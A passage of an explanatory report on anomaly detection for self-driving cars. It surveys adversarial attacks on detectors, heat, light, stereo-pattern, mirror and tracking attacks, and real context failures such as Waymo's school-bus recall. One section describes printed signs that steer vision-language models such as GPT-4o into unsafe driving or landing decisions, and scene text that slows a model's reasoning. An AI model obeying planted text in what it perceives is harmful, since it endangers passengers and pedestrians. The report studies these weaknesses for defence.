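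Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects every image that is within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. It also rejects some unaltered images, which causes false alarms.

The construction is impractical for building a classifier because searching every nearby image would take far too long, but Tramèr uses it to check published claims. One detector for small colour photographs reportedly kept 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9. If that were true, a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45 would exist, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had claimed results that implied a classifier far better than any known. Most were tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later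 broke several of them.

Detectors and classifiers have similar mathematically proven accuracy under attack. The best proven result for a detector was 37% accuracy against perturbations up to ε = 8/255, and the best for a classifier was 39% up to ε = 4/255.

The theorem shows that letting a system reject inputs roughly doubles the size of change it can withstand. A detector that does much better is still possible, but it would imply a breakthrough in classification. One gap in this argument is computing time, because a robust classifier that is too slow to use might be easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, since a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power.

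The proof also doesn't cover patch attacks, which are the most natural attacks on a road. It relies on the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch, the size of the connected area it covers, violates that inequality. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image are each a small change, but a single connected area that covers both is nearly the whole image. The theorem also doesn't cover scenes that were abnormal before the attack, because it starts from an image that the system labels correctly. Tramèr's definition counts every rejection of an altered image as a success, so a system could meet it perfectly and still raise a false alarm whenever an attacker wanted one.

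### Attacks on detectors of unusual images

Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence fail when the classifier is confidently wrong, and an attacker can cause that error deliberately. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) found that such confident errors were the main reason perturbed images evaded two of these detectors, which worked well on unmodified images.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that engineers can add to a trained classifier. The attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector. Even so, Lorenz and colleagues rated just two detectors as partly robust, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, and none as fully robust. They note that OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for such detectors, includes no attacks. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers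 in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) similarly reports that most research on runtime safety mechanisms for vehicles assumes that nobody manipulates the sensors.

Attacks on the detector itself do more damage. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) altered abnormal images to lower their anomaly scores and normal images to raise theirs, with ε = 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) did the same with ε = 8/255 to a nearest-neighbour detector that inspects photographs of manufactured goods. The last row of the table shows Khan and Krawczyk's result, and the other rows show results from Mirzaei and colleagues.

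| Detector | Test images | AUROC before attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest confidence | Small colour photographs against other collections | 0.995 | 0.000 |
| PatchCore, which compares features with stored normal ones | Average of 11 collections | 0.802 | 0.023 |
| APAE, an autoencoder with a built-in defence | Average of 11 collections | 0.630 | 0.095 |
| RODEO, trained on attacked images | Average of 11 collections | 0.837 | 0.635 |
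| Nearest neighbour on features from DINOv2, a public vision network | Manufactured goods, four normal images for reference | 0.975 | 0.258 |

At an AUROC of 0.000, every attacked abnormal image scores below every attacked normal one, so any threshold that passes even one normal image misses all the abnormal ones. These figures come from attacks on both kinds of image. A roadside attacker who wants the detector to stay silent only needs to alter the dangerous scene. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) confirms that attacking both kinds lowers the AUROC more than attacking one.

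The same paper shows that AUROC can understate the damage an attack does. When the researchers strengthened the attack on their own defended detector, its AUROC fell by only 6.72%, but its false positive rate at a fixed 95% true positive rate doubled.

Khan and Krawczyk's detector is the closest in the table to the embedding-based detectors for cars and drones. The stored feature nearest to an image region can change abruptly as the image changes, so the detector's score gives an attacker no smooth signal to follow. Khan and Krawczyk instead trained a small network to predict the distance to the nearest feature and attacked that network. Its predictions only had to rank the image regions in roughly the right order. Adding reference images alone did not help the detector, as its AUROC under attack stayed between 0.21 and 0.26 with one to eight images. However, a car company has far more recordings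 than that, and a street is much more complex than a factory photograph.

A defence raised the AUROC under the same attack to 0.762, and an attacker who knew about the defence lowered it to 0.671. That is still well above the undefended figure, so an informed attack does not always make a detector useless. RODEO's robust training had a similar effect on average, but its AUROC on manufactured goods still fell from 0.615 to 0.149.

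Some statistical tests also remain partly effective against informed attackers. *USAD* (2026) tests whether a batch of images differs as a group from normal ones. Informed attackers could suppress one of its signals, the overall spread of the images, but found it harder to suppress another, their local instability, without spoiling the attack. The main tests used batches of 50 images, which a camera recording ten frames a second takes five seconds to collect. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres.

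### Words that mislead a vision-language model

An attacker can mislead a vision-language model by placing written words in the scene, because the model can read them. *Not What You Asked For*, a 2026 paper on household robots, describes an early example in which CLIP classified an object as whatever was written on a handwritten label attached to it. *SCAM* (2025) collected real photographs that contain misleading words. *Not What You Asked For* reports that these words lowered accuracy by 26% on average across 99 vision-language models.

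In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that change what a vehicle does. They tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller open model InternVL2.5. The attacker knew the task and the model's instructions and could see its answers, but not its internal workings. In the driving task, pedestrians were crossing in front of a stationary car, and the sign was meant to make the model choose an action other than braking. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer on images not used to design the sign.

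| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the car's next action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Choose a safe roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Confirm which car is the missing police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL often gave the dangerous answer even when no sign was present, so its attack success rates overstate the effect of the attack. In the driving task, the reported ranges with and without the sign overlap.

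The attacker did not need to know exactly what the camera would see. For the landing task with GPT-4o, a sign designed for one view worked on 84% of the known images but only 48% of new ones. A sign designed for many views worked on 73% of the known images and 71% of new ones.

Burbano and colleagues also put printed signs in front of a small robot car with an obstacle in its path. GPT-4o output an instruction to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. In one answer, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision but misjudged what the scene meant, citing the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

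These models were choosing actions, and a model that only looks for anomalies might flag a strange sign as an anomaly. But the police-car task resembles the two-stage detector of Sinha and colleagues, because in both, a fast program picks out something of interest and a language model decides whether it matters. If a sign can change the decision about the police car, a similar sign might cause the detector's slower language model to dismiss a correct alarm. Measuring how often that works would require attacking the full two-stage detector.

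Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are safer. *SCAM* found that using larger language models inside these systems made them less susceptible to misleading words. Burbano and colleagues found that their signs transferred better to GPT-4o than to the smaller InternVL, which they attribute to GPT-4o's better reading. A model that reads well can recognise that a sign is irrelevant, but it can also follow a sign that a weaker model could not read. Susceptibility also varies widely between models, and *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) lists letter size, viewing angle, lighting and distance among the conditions that an attack has to work under. The rates for GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to the rates for a current model in a car.

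### False alarms as the goal

Causing a false alarm is often easier than keeping the detector silent, because the attacker doesn't have to fool the driving model. An odd but harmless object can set off the detector.

The way a detector combines its measurements can make this easier still. Khan and Krawczyk's detector divides an image into 1,024 patches and averages the highest 1% of their scores, about ten patches, so that small hazards still show in the result. An attacker can therefore cause a false alarm by raising the scores of about ten patches, but has to lower the scores of nearly all the patches that stand out to keep the detector silent.

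Raising the threshold is a poor way to reduce false alarms, because it also makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection. A second stage that dismisses harmless alarms is more promising, although an attacker can slow it down as well as mislead it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that slows a robot by making its vision-language model reason for too long. Sinha and colleagues' safety guarantee depends on the answer arriving within a time limit, so text that delays it past that limit would remove the guarantee even if the answer stayed the same.

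How much harm a forced stop does is debatable, but a car that stops in a motorway lane puts its passengers and the drivers behind it at risk. Huang and colleagues object that many studies count any malfunction as a safety failure, although a robot that stalls may not endanger anyone. Their objection is reasonable for a robot arm at a workbench. For vehicles, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) calls for a monitor that makes the system safer without making it less available, and Burbano and colleagues count slowing a vehicle or aborting its task among the attacker's aims.

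A single object that stays by the road may also affect every passing car with the same detector, and each car that asks for help takes up a remote agent's time. If Waymo's roughly 70 agents on duty each handle one car at a time, more than about 70 simultaneous requests would leave some cars waiting. The power cut in San Francisco caused such a backlog without an attacker.

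## Do these attacks work on a real vehicle on a real road?

Some attacks work on real vehicles, at least in part. Researchers have hidden pedestrians from thermal cameras on a moving car and made a vehicle misjudge the distance to the car ahead. But most tests covered only one part of the driving system, often at short range. When one team tried published attacks on traffic-sign recognition against complete commercial cars, nearly all the attacks failed.

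In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most relied on recorded data or simulators. Even a test described as "physical" may not use a full-size vehicle on a road. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack that steers a car to a place the attacker chooses, but its physical test used a small model car indoors. Tests with full-size vehicles need closed roads and safety staff. In the tests for *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one person operated the vehicle in an industrial park while another watched for traffic and held a remote emergency brake.

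### What a physical attack has to survive

A digital attack can be designed for a single image, but on a road, the size and angle of the attacker's object in the image change as the car approaches. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) used a poster on the road surface to make a camera system report an obstacle that wasn't there. The attack weakened at long range, where the poster covered little of the image, and at very short range, where part of the poster was out of view.

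Some attacks can exploit movement. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a vehicle painted with a pattern that looks different from each angle, so another car's estimate of the vehicle's position drifts as that car moves. In one case from the evaluation, which used public datasets rather than a real vehicle, the error grew from 0.31 to 0.91 metres and the approaching car braked hard. An attacker can also tamper with the victim's own car. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies a small scratch on the camera's front surface that distorts distance estimates. The attacker needs access to the parked car, and the scratch only has an effect when a bright light is in view.

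Tracking software is another obstacle to these attacks. It usually starts following an object only after several consecutive detections and drops it only after several consecutive misses, so a brief error changes nothing. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack on object detection alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to significantly affect what the car perceives.

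Other sensors may still register an object that the camera misses, but this helps only if the software gives them enough weight. Another review, also titled *SoK* (2025), describes how an attack that erases an object from the lidar data could lead to a collision, but only if the attacker keeps it going almost without a break and the software gives the lidar more weight than the other sensors. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) warns that fooling the thermal camera may be enough if the software relies on it whenever the ordinary camera picks up only darkness.

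A successful attack on perception may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detection network miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect once the researchers added tracking, planning and control.

### Heat that hides a pedestrian

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, which helps them find people in darkness or fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three camera models used in autonomous systems. The cameras adjust their contrast to the range of temperatures in view, so a very hot object beside a pedestrian can make the pedestrian fade into the background. The cameras also recalibrate every few minutes. A hot object close to the lens during recalibration can leave an afterimage, which the detection software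 may mistake for a person.

The researchers mounted the cameras on a car, drove it at 40 km/h and ran three object-detection networks on the images. The ranges and minimums in the table cover all three networks.

| Thermal camera | Pedestrian missed | False obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

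These are high rates at an ordinary town speed. However, the networks only processed the collected images and did not control the car, so the test doesn't show whether a car would have hit the pedestrian or braked for the false obstacle. The heat source also had to be between half a metre and three metres from the camera to create the afterimages.

A third effect, a ghost image caused by reflections inside the lens, was much more sensitive to movement. At night, with the camera stationary and the heat source two metres away, the ghost image fooled all three networks every time. When the camera moved towards the source at 2.5 km/h, the success rates fell to 76%, 28% and 24%.

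Adding an ordinary camera did not solve the problem. On a public dataset, the contrast effect reduced a standard accuracy score by 45% for networks that combine both kinds of image. None of the attack tests included an anomaly detector.

### Pulsed light, repeated patterns and mirrors

Many cameras merge several exposures taken in quick succession to show both bright and dark areas clearly. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light to brighten some exposures more than others, which spoiled the merged image. They tested the attack on a parked car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with the light three metres in front of the camera.

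In 23% of the frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare nearby. Without the attack, openpilot's display showed a red path when an object blocked the way. During the attack, it showed no path. Domeke and colleagues could not observe the software's internal workings and do not claim that detection or planning failed.

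In the simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and was small in daylight. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a light fixed beside the road would affect it only briefly. A light on the vehicle ahead could stay in range for longer.

The car had no anomaly detector, but another camera in the study, a home security camera, had a simple equivalent. It turns on its spotlight or infrared light when the scene seems too dark. The pulsed light triggered that response in all ten trials, while steady light and irregular flashing never did. A car with a similar check might respond to the attack by slowing or stopping, which would prevent some misses but also let an attacker force a stop.

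Stereo cameras have a different weakness. They estimate distance by finding the same point in two images and measuring how far it has shifted between them. For cameras a distance b apart, with focal length f in pixels and a shift of d pixels, the distance to the object is

Z = fb / d

In a hypothetical system with f = 1,000 and b = 0.3 metres, a point 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 20 pixels, which puts the object at 15 metres. Matching it with the neighbour on the other side gives a shift of 10 pixels, which puts the object at 30 metres.

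The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous vehicle behind it judged part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The article gives no success rates and mentions no anomaly detector. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, stresses that something like a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

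Not every repeated pattern causes this error. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeating pattern was 7 metres away, and its estimated distance was 7.1 metres. The researchers had to design the pattern more carefully to get a strong effect.

Mirrors can redirect a lidar's laser beams so that it detects a phantom object in the road. In tests reported by *MirrorGuard* (2026), the planning software stopped the vehicle in every attack episode, and a simulated car behind hit it every time. With a filter that removed more than 98% of the phantom laser returns, the vehicle never stopped. The filter protects against this particular attack by cleaning the data, not by flagging an abnormal scene.

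### An attack that exploits tracking

Tracking makes it hard to hide an object, but an attacker can also exploit the tracker's use of earlier frames. Ma, Wang and colleagues displayed a pattern on a screen at the back of a car for a few frames. The pattern made the detection network place the car slightly to one side and then lose it. The tracker estimated that the car was moving sideways and continued to predict that movement after the pattern had gone. Depending on the direction of the false movement, the approaching vehicle could treat its path as clear or treat the other car as moving into its path.

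The team filmed the screen from an approaching vehicle on real roads, taking five videos for each of 72 combinations of angle, light and background. They then ran the videos through the detection and tracking software from Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The attack succeeded 79% of the time overall, with rates of 87% on cloudy days, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night. An earlier attack on tracking never succeeded under the same conditions.

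This attacker had full knowledge of the detection network, and no real car reacted to the false movement. The team estimated the effect on driving by feeding the measured errors into the complete Apollo system in a simulator. In the detailed results, the attack had a 72% success rate at causing collisions and 83% at causing unnecessary stops, although the abstract gives 96% for the stops. At 10 km/h the attack often failed, sometimes because the tracker recovered before the car reached the obstacle.

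*ControlLoc* also comes closest to testing an anomaly detector, because it evaluates the attack against published programs that check whether a perceived scene makes sense. PercepGuard checks whether an object moves as its label suggests, for example whether a "car" moves like a car. The attack evaded it 98.8% of the time on recorded driving video, because cars drifting sideways are normal in traffic. PhySense, which also considers an object's appearance and its interactions with other objects, missed 89% of the attacks. A third program, VOGUES, was unusable when several objects were in view, because its false alarm rate on unattacked scenes averaged 95%.

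### Most sign attacks failed on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. To see whether such results hold across cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four 2023 or 2024 car models from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign with stickers and designed each one using two public networks. Not every car could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign.

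In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, the attack succeeded in every run, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks moved from one model to another.

Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is the cars' memory for signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign only has to fool the car once. If there are n independent chances and the attack succeeds with probability p at each,

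P(real sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(fake sign is accepted) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the first probability is 3.1% and the second is 96.9%. Real video frames are not independent, so the gap will usually be smaller. The same arithmetic applies to an anomaly detector that raises an alarm whenever a single frame exceeds the threshold, which is another reason it is easier to cause a false alarm than to keep the detector silent.

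Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, while the car that failed to detect stop signs had it. Differences between the public networks and the cars' own software probably matter too. An attacker who got a copy of that software could do better than these results suggest.

The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, with three runs of each combination. Zero successes in three runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, so each result is weak evidence on its own, although the pattern across all 30 is clear. The cars were driver-assistance models, and a robotaxi may use other sensors or stored maps to check a sign. Because the systems are closed, nobody outside the companies knows whether an anomaly detector was running.

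### What these rates imply for an anomaly detector

Because a miss requires both dangerous driving and a silent detector, for any given attack,

P(dangerous and silent) = P(dangerous) × P(silent | dangerous) ≤ P(dangerous)

A test without a detector measures at most the first factor, how often an attack causes dangerous driving. If that happens in 40% of attempts, the driving would be both dangerous and undetected in at most 40% of attempts. The rate could be close to 40% if the detector relies on the camera under attack, or close to zero if the detector flags the glare or the strange pattern.

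Most of the studies above don't measure the first factor, because they count missed objects or darkened frames instead of dangerous driving. Their results also don't establish an upper limit on false alarms, because a sticker that fails to hide a stop sign may still trigger the anomaly detector.

### Malicious attacks on cars in service

None of these studies documents a malicious attack on a car in service; the researchers carried out the attacks themselves. Malicious attacks may still have happened, because the review by Khan and colleagues covers published research, not police or company records. It mentions 617 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator from July 2021 to May 2024, but that figure counts crashes in general, not attacks.

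Investigators could also mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. People cannot see the heat that hides a pedestrian from a thermal camera, and an afterimage can appear minutes after the heat source is gone. Unless the car keeps its raw sensor data and someone examines it, the only evidence may be a pedestrian the car missed or a stop with no visible cause.

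## How does a system misread context when nobody is attacking it?

Software can misjudge a scene without any attacker, even when it perceives the objects correctly. This is called contextual misinterpretation. For example, a truck may be carrying traffic lights as cargo, or a line of cones may close a lane that looks open. This can lead to four errors, only some of which are failures of the anomaly detector.

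| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless novelty taken for danger | A vehicle with a mountain landscape printed across its back | False alarm |
| Familiar objects in a dangerous arrangement taken for normal | Cones that close a lane | Miss |
| An object given the wrong role | Traffic lights on a truck, treated as working signals | Miss, if the detector makes the same mistake |
| A correct alarm followed by the wrong response | A car that detects flood water and slows but does not stop | The detector works and the car is still in danger |

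### Harmless novelty taken for danger

Most anomaly scores measure how rare a scene is, but most rare sights on a road are harmless. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve difficult scenes collected from public reports, including one of a vehicle with a mountain landscape printed on it. An alarm over this scene would be false if the driving model recognises the vehicle, but correct if the model mistakes the printed mountains for open terrain.

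Detectors based on language models can make this error because the question they are asked is too broad. Elhafsi and colleagues asked whether anything in the scene might confuse the car, and almost anything might. Loukas and colleagues argue that the language model needs to know the particular car's strengths and limits, since a car tuned for congested streets fails in different places from one tuned for rural highways. Their own instructions give the model only a rough idea of those limits, by asking it to reason step by step about what might cause unsafe behaviour.

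### Familiar objects in a dangerous arrangement

A detector can miss a dangerous arrangement if it scores the objects one by one. Suppose it scores each object by how rarely it appears in normal recordings and adds up the results:

s(objects) = −ln P(truck) − ln P(traffic light)

In a hypothetical set of recordings, half of the scenes contain a truck and 40% contain a traffic light. The score is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, which is low because both objects are common. If a traffic light rides on a truck in only one scene in a million, scoring the arrangement gives a very different result:

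s(arrangement) = −ln(0.000001) = 13.8

With a threshold of 7, only the second score raises an alarm. But a truck carrying a grand piano may be just as rare, and it would get the same score despite posing no unusual danger. Scoring arrangements therefore catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms over harmless novelty. Avoiding both missed dangers and false alarms requires a detector that accounts for what an arrangement means for traffic, which is the main reason researchers turned to language models.

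Some traffic situations can only be understood by watching them over time. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* describes the rolling road block, which police in California use to clear a stretch of freeway. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. A Waymo robotaxi caught behind one tried to drive past, and the patrol car held it back. A human driver knows from the weaving to stay behind, but any single image from the robotaxi's cameras would show only a police car ahead and perhaps an open lane beside it.

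### An object given the wrong role

Driving software usually attaches a rule, such as "obey the colour of a traffic light", to each category of object. Whether the rule applies depends on the object's role in the scene, such as whether the light is fixed to a pole or lying on a truck, and whether it is switched on. If the software identifies the category but not the role, it follows the rule even where the rule doesn't apply.

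Two of the cases that Loukas and colleagues collected are of this kind. One car mistook the inactive traffic lights on a maintenance truck for roadside signals and stopped too early. Another halted in flowing traffic because the truck ahead had graphics resembling stop signs on its back. In a third case, a car identified the wagons of a passing train as buses, which is an ordinary perception error because the category itself was wrong. Training on more pictures of trains might correct that error, but a car whose network already recognises traffic lights perfectly can still stop for one carried on a truck.

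All three errors would tend to make a car stop unnecessarily. A wrong role can also make a car move when it should stay put, as Waymo's cars did beside school buses.

### A correct alarm and the wrong response

The software can also recognise a danger and respond to it wrongly. Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that its cars on faster roads could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, and slow down without stopping (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A better detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the hazard.

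The best-known case happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a collision.

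The software detected that something had gone wrong but misidentified what it was. A test that only counted alarms would have scored this as a success. Pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, but it is dangerous with a person under the car, so choosing the right fallback depends on reading the scene correctly.

### Testing language models on staged scenes

Elhafsi and colleagues named these failures "semantic anomalies" in 2023. They argued that no single component is at fault. The camera and recognition software work, and the planning software applies its rules to what it receives, but no component distinguishes a traffic light that directs traffic from one carried on a truck. In their driving simulations, the car followed fixed rules, which makes such errors easy to produce. They also tested the approach on a robot arm with a learned controller.

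Their detector caught most of the staged anomalies but also often raised false alarms. Sinha and colleagues' later two-stage detector still relied on a large language model to judge the context after an alarm.

Elhafsi and colleagues invented the anomalies themselves, so their result could not show how such a detector would handle situations that trouble real cars. Loukas and colleagues set out to test that.

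### Testing language models on real scenes

The twelve scenes in this test include the printed mountains, the carried traffic lights and the graphics resembling stop signs. They also include cyclists pictured in an advertisement on the back of a vehicle, lines of salt that look like lane markings, and a traffic officer directing cars by hand.

Loukas and colleagues processed each image in three steps:

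1. OWL-ViT, a program that searches an image for whatever a written phrase describes, looked for ordinary road objects and for unusual ones.
2. The objects it found became a description of the scene in words.
3. A language model read the description, reasoned step by step, and answered "Normal" or "Anomaly" with a confidence in per cent.

They gave the same descriptions to four open models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows how often each model reported at least 50% confidence that the scene was an anomaly, calculated from the published answers.

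| Language model | Scenes at 50% or more | Scenes below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 11 of 12 | Traffic officer |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 of 12 | Cyclist advertisement, waving flags |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 9 of 12 | Cyclist advertisement, carried traffic lights, printed stop signs |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8 of 12 | Cyclist advertisement, salt lines, printed stop signs, traffic officer |

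All four models gave a confidence of at least 50% in only six of the twelve scenes. For the truck carrying traffic lights, confidence ranged from 18% to 85%, although every model had read the same description. Model size did not explain the differences, since the largest model, Nemotron, gave the lowest score for the truck.

The models disagreed most about the traffic officer. Mixtral and Nemotron gave the scene 85% and 82%, while Llama and Qwen gave it 10% and 5%. The car in the original incident could not interpret the officer's gestures and stopped. A low score is still a reasonable answer to the question "Is this scene abnormal?", because people find an officer directing traffic normal. A detector that scores abnormality can therefore miss an everyday scene that its own car cannot handle.

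The confidence figures are also hard to turn into alarms. Loukas and colleagues report that Mixtral classified all twelve scenes as anomalies, two of them with a confidence of 5%. Mixtral therefore caught all twelve if the word "Anomaly" triggers the alarm, but missed two if the alarm requires a confidence of 50%.

### Why these results say little about a car on the road

The published results include no ordinary scenes, so they give no false alarm rate, and a program that always answered "Anomaly" would score twelve out of twelve.

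Loukas and colleagues also helped the object detector considerably by including search phrases written for the twelve scenes, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". If the detector found a match, the language model read a sentence that already stated what was odd. Nobody can write such a phrase in advance for a road scene that nobody has foreseen, so the test mainly shows whether a language model can see the significance of an oddity that someone else has described. The phrase for the salt lines was less helpful, because "a series of parallel continuous thin stripes" does not mention salt or explain why the stripes might mislead a car.

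Twelve scenes are too few for a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample of difficult scenes, 11 out of 12 would be statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between 62% and 99.8%. The researchers instead picked them by hand from public reports. The collection also mixes different kinds of problem. In one scene, a curtain of water hides a pedestrian dummy, which is a visibility problem. In another, someone has placed a panel with a realistic picture of a road across the real road, which is closer to an attack. For five of the twelve, including the cyclist advertisement and the salt lines, the descriptions cover what might go wrong instead of what a car did.

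Current language models are much stronger than these four, and many can take images as input directly, which Loukas and colleagues name as the next step. A newer model would probably do better on the same scenes, but measuring its miss rate and false alarm rate would still require a test that includes ordinary scenes and gives no hints.

### How Waymo's cars misread stopped school buses

Companies' mandatory filings with the regulator describe context errors in more detail than most studies do. On September 22, 2025, in Atlanta, a Waymo robotaxi with no safety driver came out of a side street towards a school bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out, and another arm extended at the front to keep children clear of the bumper. The robotaxi stopped at first, then drove around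 the front of the bus, near the children, and down the road along the bus's other side.

The regulator opened an investigation on October 17. It knew of one incident, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the investigators judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

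The software assigned the bus the wrong role, in the sense described above. The car had slowed or stopped for the bus, so the software had recognised it well enough to yield. It then treated the bus as a vehicle trying to get past, when the bus had stopped to hold up traffic.

According to Waymo, the error appeared only with a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars began to predict wrongly that they were blocking a bus, which made an old rule about priority vehicles dangerous in encounters where it had been harmless. A detector that compares scenes with recordings of normal driving would probably not have raised an alarm, because the buses and streets had not changed and a stopped school bus is a familiar sight. The case closely fits Dario and colleagues' point that an update can change which scenes a driving model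 can handle.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction across the fleet between November 5 and November 17. The corrected software no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and on December 2 it decided to file a recall. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the error.

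### A right question and a wrong answer

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more school bus incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The district had by then documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Topka, the director of the regulator's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so.

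On January 12, 2026, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly told a waiting car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Waymo had finished installing the correction eight weeks earlier.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the robotaxi was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed on the robotaxi's side of the road before the agent replied. When the robotaxi moved off, the vehicle behind it followed. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, only the robotaxi had Waymo's software. This gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, but observations from one street on one morning are too few to settle it.

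The software correction could not have prevented the agent's mistake, because it dealt with a different cause. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No".

### Did the correction work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents found in its earlier investigation happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the installation. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

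The correction may have worked even if most incidents came after it, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the installation was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks followed before the query opened. Suppose the cars met the same number of buses each week and the correction cut the rate of incidents by 70%. The later period would then contain as many incidents as 36 × 0.3 = 10.8 weeks at the old rate, more than the nine weeks' worth before it.

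Waymo has replied that it made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to a company statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, so the statement does not show that the incidents stopped. If they had also stopped by the end of March, the incidents after the correction would all fall within about 15 school weeks. On the same assumptions, the correction would have cut the weekly rate by less than 40% during that time, since 15 × 0.6 = 9.

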